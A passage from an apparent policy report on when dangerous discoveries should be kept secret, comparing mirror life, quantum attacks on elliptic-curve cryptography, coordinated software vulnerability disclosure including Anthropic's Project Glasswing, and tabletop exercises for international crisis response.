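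No treaty body seems to have taken up mirror organisms by early 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* asked forecasters whether a forum such as the Biological Weapons Convention or the G7 would do so by the end of 2030, which suggests that none had yet.

Scientists disagree much more about the steps towards a mirror cell. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. The most disputed step is a mirror ribosome, the large structure that would assemble mirror proteins. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker suggested that it might be one, while another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce risk. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes Sebastian Oehm,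 a co-author of a later warning. He wants a line well short of the final step, because if the line were just before disaster, crossing it even slightly would be dangerous.

Negotiators would have the same difficulty as the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games because nobody knows how many steps are safe. Each laboratory can therefore tell itself that one more adds little risk. Some scientists also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, that several common antibiotics should still work, and that drug-resistant natural pathogens are probably a greater threat. Researchers can test some of these claims on isolated mirror molecules without making anything alive.

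The early warning about mirror life left plenty of time for this argument. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published on 17 November 2026, still puts the capability 10 to 30 years away. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts the early warning with the case of the atomic bomb, where governments created a UN commission only after Hiroshima and were already too late. It is unclear whether governments will use the extra years, because a distant danger also gives them little reason to hurry.

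### A proof in place of a circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin payments, web traffic and electronic passports. It relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but that a large enough quantum computer could solve with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. Nobody has built one that large, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be.

In mid-2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney found a way to cut the computing resources needed for the attack by a factor of about ten. He improved a circuit, or list of elementary operations on quantum bits (qubits), for the most demanding part of the calculation. Google announced the improvement at the end of March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical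 qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, could break a key in minutes. The team did not publish the circuits.

Google's researchers could not wait until everyone had installed a repair, as is usual with ordinary software. Replacing the cryptography will take years, and some owners of old Bitcoin have lost their keys and cannot move their money to safety. But complete silence could have left people believing they had more time than they did. An unsupported claim could also have done harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on confidence, which a false alarm can damage. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google consulted the American government, and they urge other teams to adopt the same method. They mention no international body that could have examined the circuits in confidence.

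Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a public program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. A zero-knowledge proof would show that somebody ran the program correctly and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

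In Google's case the secret input was the circuit, and the public program was an examiner:

1. The program turned the circuit's own data into 9,024 random-looking test questions, so that Google could not choose easy ones.
2. It simulated the circuit on every question, and would have stopped with an error if any answer had been wrong.
3. It counted the circuit's qubits and operations and compared them with the limits that Google had stated.
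4. A separate tool produced a short mathematical proof that this whole run had taken place and ended without error.
5. Anyone could then check the short proof without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers to 1 per cent of possible questions, its chance of answering all 9,024 test questions correctly would be 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10³⁹. A cheat could alter the circuit slightly to get a new set of questions, but no computer could make enough attempts for this to work. A circuit that passes may still fail on a few rare inputs, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate this.

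The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof tests only one component of the attack. The figure of half a million qubits also assumes that engineers can keep errors as rare in a huge machine as they are in small ones. The consultancy still thought the evidence strong enough to advise all its clients to design new systems that can resist quantum computers. It also worried that other groups could follow the precedent and ask the world to rely on evidence that nobody can fully examine.

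In mid-April, about two weeks after the announcement, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a forged proof that Google's own checker accepted. It appeared to show a circuit that used fewer qubits than either of Google's and none of the most demanding operations, of which Google's circuits need more than two million. Ryan had exploited mistakes in the examining program that let him hide operations from the counter and use steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. He had not found a better attack or broken the mathematics of the proof. He could have claimed any number of the most demanding operations, including a believable one.

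Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim was unaffected. But a government could use such a forgery to frighten a rival or a market. Trail of Bits said these systems move trust away from scientific experts and towards programming languages, compilers and proof tools. Testing such tools would take time, so states would have to do it before an emergency.

### Two months to a reconstruction

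On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). One version used 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's corresponding version used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million. In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) counts 63 days between Google's announcement and the reconstruction.

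Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that colleagues had questioned whether publishing was wise, and that the proof was a compromise. The team had not expected the secret to last the year. They had already published the main idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, because many circuits use the same basic operations. Schrottenloher read that paper and made the connection.

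Gidney gives three further reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and the field is so small that the number working on it could grow a hundredfold. Those people also know that a solution exists, so they need not fear wasting their time. And violent people can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

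The first of these predictions came true quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved circuits of this type. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of resource-intensive operations, and lower scores were better. By 26 July the best score was about 1.5 billion, half the figure for Google's circuit. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) lists a leading entry of 12 November whose qubit and operation counts multiply to about 0.89 billion. The contest circuits do a slightly different job from Google's, so Long and colleagues do not claim to have strictly beaten it. One of them, Justin Drake, also co-wrote Google's paper.

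Gidney is persuasive about his own field. Two months of secrecy could not protect anyone, because changing to new cryptography takes years, and Google's own target for completing the change is 2029. The secrecy also did no visible harm, because nobody could have used the circuits without a machine that does not yet exist. For the same reason, the case is not evidence of what would happen if a finding were published openly and an attacker could use it the next day. Gidney put the chance that such a machine could exist within years at between 10 and 50 per cent.

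His second and third objections also apply to warnings between states. A proof that a government can strike first safely might persuade its rivals that the danger is real, but it would also reveal which laboratory to steal from or bomb.

Zero-knowledge proofs could still help with some dangers, since they can make a warning credible without revealing the secret to inspectors. However, they work only if a program can check the claim. A program can run a circuit and count its parts, but it cannot establish that a pathogen would spread among people, because nobody can yet simulate the biology reliably.

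### Early warnings, intermediaries and hints

| Finding | Who had it during the secrecy | Channel | How long it stayed secret | What secrecy bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | A few physicists | Private letters and cables | Weeks | Almost nothing |
| Work towards a bomb, from 1940 | British and American scientists and officials, then Soviet spies | A committee that read papers for journals | Until 1945 for the public | Possibly a German mistake over graphite |
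| Airborne bird flu | Both teams, reviewers, board members and some colleagues | None for restricted sharing | About six months after the board's advice | A pause in research and new American rules |
| AI-designed toxins | Screening suppliers and officials, then approved applicants | An industry consortium, then IBBIS | About fourteen months, and longer for the sensitive data | Better screening |
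| Mirror bacteria | A working group, then everyone | A journal article | Less than a year of private study | Time for a careful risk assessment |
| Quantum circuits | Google and its co-authors | A zero-knowledge proof | 63 days after the announcement | Very little |

Secrecy was most useful in the toxin case, because the people who knew could repair something while they kept quiet. There was nothing comparable to repair in the bird flu case, so each month of delay was less useful. The delay in releasing the quantum circuits would have been useful only if it had lasted for years.

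The toxin and bird flu cases are also the best test of what an intermediary can do. In both, a leading journal wanted to publish biological findings that other scientists had good reasons to study. In 2012 nobody could hold the sensitive details of the bird flu work, so the choice was to publish everything or withhold it from people who needed it. By 2025 IBBIS could hold the details of the toxin work. Other things had changed too, but participants at the 2012 meeting had cited the lack of such a system as a reason for full publication. Building one in the few weeks available then would have been very difficult.

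The mirror bacteria group avoided most of this difficulty by speaking early and in general terms. Szilard also recognised his danger early, but by the time he approached Joliot, several laboratories were one measurement away from the answer. Early warnings rest on weaker evidence. Perrin can reasonably doubt that an organism nobody has made would cause harm, whereas few physicists doubted the neutrons once three groups had counted them. This suggests that a treaty should require consultation once a concern is plausible, without requiring proof.

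Hints that a result was possible appear to have helped others find several of these secrets sooner. Gidney had his improvement for about ten months before Google announced it, and nobody is known to have matched it in that time, but someone did within two months of the announcement. This is partly because the team published the key idea only in October 2025, though even then nobody publicly worked out the improvement for about five months. The Berlin discovery had a similar effect in 1939, when several laboratories began looking for the extra neutrons within weeks.

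A notification duty could have the same effect if a state had to tell every other government that it had found a dangerous technique. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring states to send the first notice only to a small panel that governments had already agreed to trust.

### Secrets that nobody discovered

These cases may understate how well secrecy works. If scientists hid twenty dangerous findings and five came out, historians would know only about the five failures. A researcher who noticed a danger, told nobody and moved to another subject would leave no record unless they spoke about it later, as Joseph Rotblat did.

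In a few cases, secret research became known only because the people who had kept it secret eventually disclosed it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. American academics reinvented it by 1977, but GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997. IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it quiet at the American government's request. Academics published the same method about sixteen years later.

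In both cases the owners made no announcement, so outsiders had no hint that there was anything to find. Each organisation also had employees who were used to keeping secrets, and neither needed help from foreign governments. A state that wants others to help contain a technological vulnerability has to tell them about it, and usually also has to give up some control.

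## Secret repair of software flaws across borders

Unlike the physicists and virologists, software engineers have a routine for handling dangerous discoveries. Every month people find thousands of software flaws, mistakes in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a machine. The finders usually tell whoever can repair the software before they tell anyone else, and rival companies in several countries may have to work on the repair together. Engineers call this coordinated disclosure. It happens so often that researchers can measure how long flaws stay secret and how quickly defences spread.

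A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is.
3. The finder and the maintainers agree on an embargo, a period in which only those who need the finding to prepare a defence know about it. They write the repair, called a patch, and bring in other suppliers whose products share the flaw.
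4. All the suppliers release their patches at once. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so a supplier that moved early would expose the others' customers.
5. The finder and the maintainers publish a description of the flaw.

The embargo normally has a time limit, so that a company cannot put off acting on a report indefinitely. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update by the AI company Anthropic on its own search for flaws, gives the convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The finder, not a regulator, usually enforces this limit by threatening to publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the whole process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until there is no one left to tell.

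CERT/CC, the first coordination centre, was set up after an emergency in which few people knew whom to call. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between machines and overloaded perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Programmers at several universities worked out repairs within about a day, but many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them and so could not receive the instructions by email. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had funded CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, with a 24-hour telephone line. Many countries now have similar teams, and PortSwigger, a security company, reports that the teams' international confederation has issued guidelines for embargoes involving many suppliers.

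### The naming flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as google.com into the numerical address of a computer. A server looking up a name accepts the first reply that carries the right transaction number, one of 65,536. Attackers could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but they got few chances because the server stored the true address for some time after each lookup. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could force repeated lookups by requesting invented names, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. Eventually a forged reply would match, and the attacker could redirect everything the server sent to google.com. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that some of Kaminsky's test attacks took only ten seconds.

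Sixteen experts met in secret at a Microsoft office near Seattle on 31 March. Many had no idea why they were there, according to Santa Clara Magazine. They chose a stopgap that made attackers guess a second random number along with the first, which raised the number of combinations to about a billion. The stopgap also revealed little about the flaw.

*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) recounts that CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 suppliers. It first sent a questionnaire that gave no details of the flaw, to find out which suppliers had written their own DNS software, and only later sent an encrypted technical message. The flaw stayed secret, partly by luck, for the fourteen weeks until the suppliers released their patches together on 8 July. If all 150 had known the details and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking them, a leak within that time would have been more likely than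 not.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days while administrators installed the patch. Claburn (2008) reports in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that one researcher, Pieter de Boer, worked out the flaw 51 hours after the announcement, but this did not become public until August. Others doubted that there was much to find, and Kaminsky won over two prominent sceptics by explaining the flaw on a private call. On 21 July, thirteen days after the announcement, another researcher published a guess about the flaw, and the employer of one of the former sceptics posted a full explanation. The company soon took it down, but copies had already spread.

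Working attack code appeared two days after the leak, and investigators confirmed real attacks on 30 July. Faber found that the share of home users' systems still vulnerable fell from 70 to 47 per cent over the first weekend. Among larger organisations' servers, the share started at 62 per cent and was still about 25 per cent a month later. Faber concludes that responsible disclosure worked. CERT/CC was judging its own operation, but the known damage was small; in one case attackers put advertisements on a fake Google home page.

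As with Google's quantum circuits, the secret became harder to keep once the public knew it existed. The response also depended heavily on Kaminsky's contacts and good intentions. MIT Technology Review pointed out that nobody was in charge of fixing flaws in the internet as a whole.

### Who heard first about Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws that let a malicious program use traces of this early work to read passwords and other data it should not have access to. They affected most of the world's computers. Google researchers reported the flaws to Intel in June 2017, and the companies involved later settled on 9 January 2018 for the announcement, far beyond the usual 90 days of secrecy.

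The embargo ended six days before that date. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed an unusually hurried change to the way the system protects its memory. Journalists published an outline of the problem on 2 January, and the companies lifted the embargo the next day.

The dispute that followed was over the order in which Intel had told others about the flaws. According to Digital Trends, Intel had told Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba beforehand. It told the American government's computer emergency team only on 3 January. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) quotes Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, who thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government had known, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba said the idea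 that it had shared the information with its government was speculative and baseless, and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. No evidence has emerged that China used the flaws.

Intel said in its defence that attackers had not yet exploited the flaws and that it had meant to brief the government before 9 January. It had told the companies that could build and install repairs, which is a sensible way to decide whom to tell. But HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government* describes how homeland security officials learned of the problem on the day the news broke and could not advise anyone. MeriTalk reports that John Thune, the committee's chairman, said at a Senate hearing in July 2018 that only IBM had contacted the government beforehand and that no supplier had asked CERT/CC to help. The country had run that coordination centre for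 nearly thirty years, and this was one of the largest cases in its history.

A company may also have good reason not to tell a government about a software flaw, because intelligence agencies collect flaws to use as weapons. The National Security Agency had reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool in April 2017. A month later, criminals or spies used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

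### Laws that put states on the list

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to its industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry passes reports on to bodies connected with China's main civilian intelligence service.

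The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws only when attackers are already exploiting them, starting on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a shared platform. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other member states, but may hold the report back on security grounds.

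More than fifty security specialists objected to a draft of the act in 2023. They warned that it would give dozens of agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final text keeps the reporting duty, but a leak would do less harm because the duty covers only flaws already under attack, which at least one attacker knows about. China's rule has no such restriction, so the state can learn of flaws that no other attacker knows about and could use them in its own attacks.

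Both laws require notification within short deadlines, so more people learn of a flaw before a patch is ready. A company that sells the same product in China and Europe may have to tell two rival authorities about an exploited flaw within days. An international duty to report dangerous techniques would have the same weakness if the body receiving the report also wanted to use them.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

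Two studies from 2017 give very different rates of independent rediscovery for software flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined just over 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private group had kept secret. The exploits and the flaws behind them survived for nearly seven years on average. Outsiders found less than 1 per cent of the flaws within 90 days and about 6 per cent within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of some 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. A second finder discovered between 15 and 20 per cent of these flaws within a year, and 20 per cent of the Android flaws within 90 days.

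The rediscovery rate *r* is about 0.06 a year in RAND's study and about 0.2 in Herr and colleagues' study, with Android near 0.9. The gap comes largely from what each team could observe. RAND studied flaws held by people who looked for ones that would stay hidden, and its researchers could count a second discovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to companies whose popular products attract many researchers, often using the same tools and hoping for a reward. Flaws under embargo are usually of this second kind, so Herr and colleagues' estimate is the better guide for disclosure. RAND's would be more useful to a spy agency deciding whether to keep an old exploit.

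### Minutes instead of months

Both studies predate AI systems that can search code for flaws by themselves. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious flaw in Linux's networking code, and another researcher independently reported the same flaw nine hours later. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

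AI has also shortened the time from a hint to an attack. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, saw attempts to exploit a flaw about ten minutes after programmers publicly shared the patch for discussion. He then found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relayed his warning that open-source projects will have to change how they respond, because a rumour can now be enough to find a flaw.

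An embargo on two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, failed in this way two months later. The security company Wiz had found the first flaw with the help of AI on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report on 21 September and planned to release the patch on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online with a wrong severity score and no technical details. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Meanwhile, another company that had reported the flaws mistakenly published a video of its attack, which revealed slightly more about them. Working exploits were circulating by that night, before anyone could install the patch.

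In 2008 attackers needed a full explanation and two days. They now need much less explanation and time, although the PHP video gave them more than a bare rumour. A contributor to Openwall's mailing-list debate *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) pointed out that if the second finder is malicious, the first may be keeping an embargo while attacks are already under way. These are incidents rather than a measured rate, and people are more likely to write about the frightening ones. But they are all reasons for shorter embargoes, while the growing number of reports leaves maintainers with less time for each.

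### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It instead gave the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All of those named are headquartered in the United States.

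By May, governments, intelligence agencies and banks that lacked access were seeking it from Anthropic, according to Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter. In June, after working with the American government and others, the company gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. From August, business customers could have a successor model scan their code, but they received only its findings, not the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A private company had decided which countries' infrastructure would get a head start, and the other countries could not appeal through any treaty or international body.

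Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings and write reports on the real ones, though many maintainers have asked for reports without this check. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. The name of the affected program stays secret until the embargo ends, so an attacker learns almost nothing about where to look.

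The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted to Openwall (2026) and from the company's update that day. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
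| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a staggering failure and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied. The higher number is the better measure of repair. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on flaws and Cornelißen runs a small rival scanner.

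Their complaint about the burden on maintainers is well founded. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic itself says some maintainers asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The table excludes the partners' internal repairs.

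VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because successful secret repair would produce the same low number. The number of findings marked as duplicates is more informative. It rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Some of these may be old entries that Anthropic reclassified in a batch, but VulnCheck's explanation, that other people find and fix flaws while the reports wait, fits the other evidence from 2026.

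Mythos Preview resembles a technological vulnerability more than any single flaw does, because nobody can patch the ability to find flaws. Restricting the model could only allow more time for repairs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By late September, Anthropic's tests, quoted by Willison, showed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, took full control of a program in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Earlier models had never done so. Mythos Preview's lead over freely available models was therefore less than six months on this measure, and repairs to open-source software were still far from finished.

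### What makes software an easier case

Suppliers can remove the danger of a software flaw by copying a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but there would be no such fix for an easily made bomb.

The people who could repair the DNS flaw were few, already knew each other and wanted the same outcome. Sixteen of them met in one room, and none of their employers would have gained by leaving its customers exposed. By contrast, if a government found a way to strike first safely, its rivals would have to ask it to give up that advantage.

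Failures in repairing software flaws are usually survivable. A quarter of the servers that Faber monitored were still vulnerable after a month, but the internet kept working. The PHP embargo collapsed before the patch was out, but administrators could still install the patch the next day. Protecting three quarters of the world would achieve very little, however, against a technology that could destroy civilisation from a single unpoliced country.

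Engineers have also had a lot of practice. VulnCheck counts 93,450 flaws published between January and early November 2026, and each was a chance to learn who answers messages, which suppliers leak and how long a repair takes. Governments don't have frequent small emergencies from which to learn how rivals would behave in a large one.

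## Exercises and paper tests of response plans

Real emergencies are rare, so governments have to practise on invented ones. In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts discuss what they would do as a fictional crisis develops. In a paper test, researchers apply a set of rules to past incidents to see which would have set off an alarm.

### The parts of a plan

A complete plan has seven parts:

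1. A trigger, the condition that activates everything else.
2. A notification duty that specifies who must report, to whom and how soon.
3. A secure channel, with someone at each end who can confirm that a message is genuine.
4. A means of checking the claim, such as inspectors, measurements or tests.
5. A rule on who decides, and by what majority.
6. A list of actions that members must take once the decision-makers raise the alarm.
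7. An end date, when emergency measures lapse unless members renew them.

Few real arrangements have all seven. The health regulations, for example, contain no binding list of actions. Negotiators focused on how to start a response can easily overlook the end date, but governments may grant emergency powers more readily if the powers expire.

### Triggers that do not name the danger

A trigger based on effects, like the one in the health regulations, doesn't draw attention to a particular technique. It might cover any method that would probably let ten people with $1 million kill 10,000 others, whether the method used pathogens, bombs or something nobody has thought of. But somebody has to estimate the probability in each case, and a government that wants to stay silent can choose a low estimate.

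Broad capabilities are easier to test. A rule could apply to any AI system that can take over a well-defended computer network without human help, whatever method it uses. Evaluators could run the system against a practice network and see whether it succeeds. This approach works only for capabilities that people can already imagine.

States could also publish a general rule and keep a precise list of techniques in a confidential annex. Officials would find the list easier to apply than the rule, but nearly two hundred governments could not keep it secret for long, and parliaments would have to approve a text they could not read. If the states published a hash of the annex, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, they could at least check later that nobody had altered it.

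The remaining option is a trusted body, like the one Carnegie and Carson recommend, that would see the details of each case and publish only its conclusions. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a rehearsal of a similar body. Scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste for two days and simulated an advisory body for the treaty, with AI and biosecurity as the test topic. They were discussing a general topic, though, and examining one country's secret would be much harder for such a body.

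### An invented event

Suppose 40 states have adopted a plan with the effects-based trigger above. A university laboratory in one of them finds a method that meets the trigger, and other researchers are likely to publish the same method in 60 days.

| Day | What the plan requires | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The head of the laboratory reports to a national office | The head does not realise that the trigger applies, or fears losing credit for the work |
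| 3–5 | The office confirms that the trigger applies and notifies an international panel | The defence ministry wants to keep the method, so the assessment drags on |
| 6 | The panel's duty officer authenticates the message | The named contact has retired and nobody else has the key |
| 7–16 | Three experts visit the laboratory and test the claim | The government rejects an expert from a rival state |
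| 17–18 | The panel votes by a two-thirds majority to raise the alarm | Members ask for more data or suspect a trick |
| 19–32 | All 40 states restrict ten materials without learning why | Ministers lack the legal power, or companies go to court |
| 33–120 | Cleared scientists build a defence, and the panel reviews the restrictions monthly | The method leaks before the defence is ready |
| 121 | The restrictions end unless the panel renews them, and the panel publishes an account | A government that likes its new powers keeps them |

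Only two of the ten materials are related to the method. The other eight are included to stop outsiders from guessing the method, and including them makes the restrictions more expensive. The plan also assumes that buyers cannot easily get the two materials from countries outside the plan.

The activation time *A* is 32 days, which leaves 28 to spare, so two delays of two weeks would use up the margin. If each of the six steps up to day 32 has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If rehearsal raises each step's chance to 98 per cent, the chance that all six finish on time rises to 89 per cent. This improvement is the main argument for exercises, and also a response to Hanson's worry that activation slows as institutions age.

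### Pandemics in Munich

Between 2019 and 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference held five exercises on biological disasters. The first concerned an engineered plague. In the scenario, described in NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response*, investigators traced the strain to terrorists in a neighbouring country, and the UN Security Council then called an emergency meeting. Cameron, Katz and colleagues (2019), in *A Spreading Plague*, reported major gaps in coordination, information sharing, financing and attribution (working out who was responsible). The Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security's *Tabletop Exercise on the International Response to Deliberate Biological Events* adds that health, security and humanitarian organisations lacked trust and standard procedures for working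 together.

The 2021 exercise took place online with 19 players, including a White House official, the head of China's disease control centre and WHO's emergencies chief. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario, in which terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus at railway stations in a fictional country, Brinia. At first the players knew of 1,421 cases and four deaths. Seven months later there were 70 million cases, and by the end 3.2 billion people had caught the disease and 271 million had died. Over those first seven months, cases doubled about every two weeks on average, so a month's delay would have roughly quadrupled the number.

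Brinia reported the outbreak promptly and welcomed investigators, so the early steps of the plan went about as well as they could. The players still found problems at three later points.

The players thought WHO's alarm system encouraged delay. At the time, WHO could either declare an emergency or not, and officials with only two choices tend to wait until they are sure. The players wanted a graded scale like the one for hurricanes.

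The second weakness was in national action. The players wanted every government to set triggers in advance and act on them with "no regrets", before it was certain of the threat. If early measures cause a loss of 1 unit, and waiting for proof causes an extra loss of 50 when the threat is real, a government should act whenever the chance of a real threat is above 2 per cent. But at that threshold up to 49 alarms in 50 may be false, so the losses from the first measures have to be small enough to bear repeatedly. In the script, a country that acted early fared much better than one that did not. The designers wrote that difference into the story, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

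Nobody was clearly responsible for investigating an outbreak of unknown origin. WHO handles disease and the UN secretary-general can investigate suspected attacks, but their roles are unclear when nobody knows whether an outbreak was an attack. NTI proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to fill the gap between them. The need for one had also been a main topic of the two previous exercises, in 2019 and 2020, Yassif and colleagues note, but no government had closed the gap.

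*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports on the most recent exercise, in which an extremist group poses as a start-up company and uses AI design tools to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. None of the 14 players favoured waiting to see how the danger developed. They agreed that existing security arrangements were inadequate but had little interest in creating new ones. They did want an official international forum that could, among other things, discuss "red lines", capability levels fixed in advance that should prompt immediate intervention. They strongly supported controlling who may use the most powerful design tools but disagreed about punishments, partly because some doubted that states would ever agree on enforcement.

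Some of what NTI recommended after 2021 has since happened. IBBIS, which now holds the sensitive data on AI-designed toxins, grew out of NTI's plan for a new biosecurity body. A fund for pandemic preparedness opened at the World Bank in 2022, and the amended health regulations contain a second level of alarm. The exercises deserve only part of the credit, because COVID-19 was a much stronger reason to make the same changes. NTI's staff also wrote the recommendations themselves and did not ask the players to endorse them.

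### Asteroids on paper

Specialists in planetary defence have rehearsed asteroid impacts at their international conferences since 2013. In the 2019 exercise, about 200 astronomers, engineers and emergency planners spent a week planning a response to a fictional asteroid heading for Denver. The space powers sent spacecraft to ram it and pushed the main body off course, but a fragment about 60 metres across broke away towards New York. A nuclear device might have deflected the fragment, but political disagreement prevented its use, and the fragment destroyed the city. The exercise included a dispute over partial deflection, which governments never had to face with the asteroid 2024 YR4.

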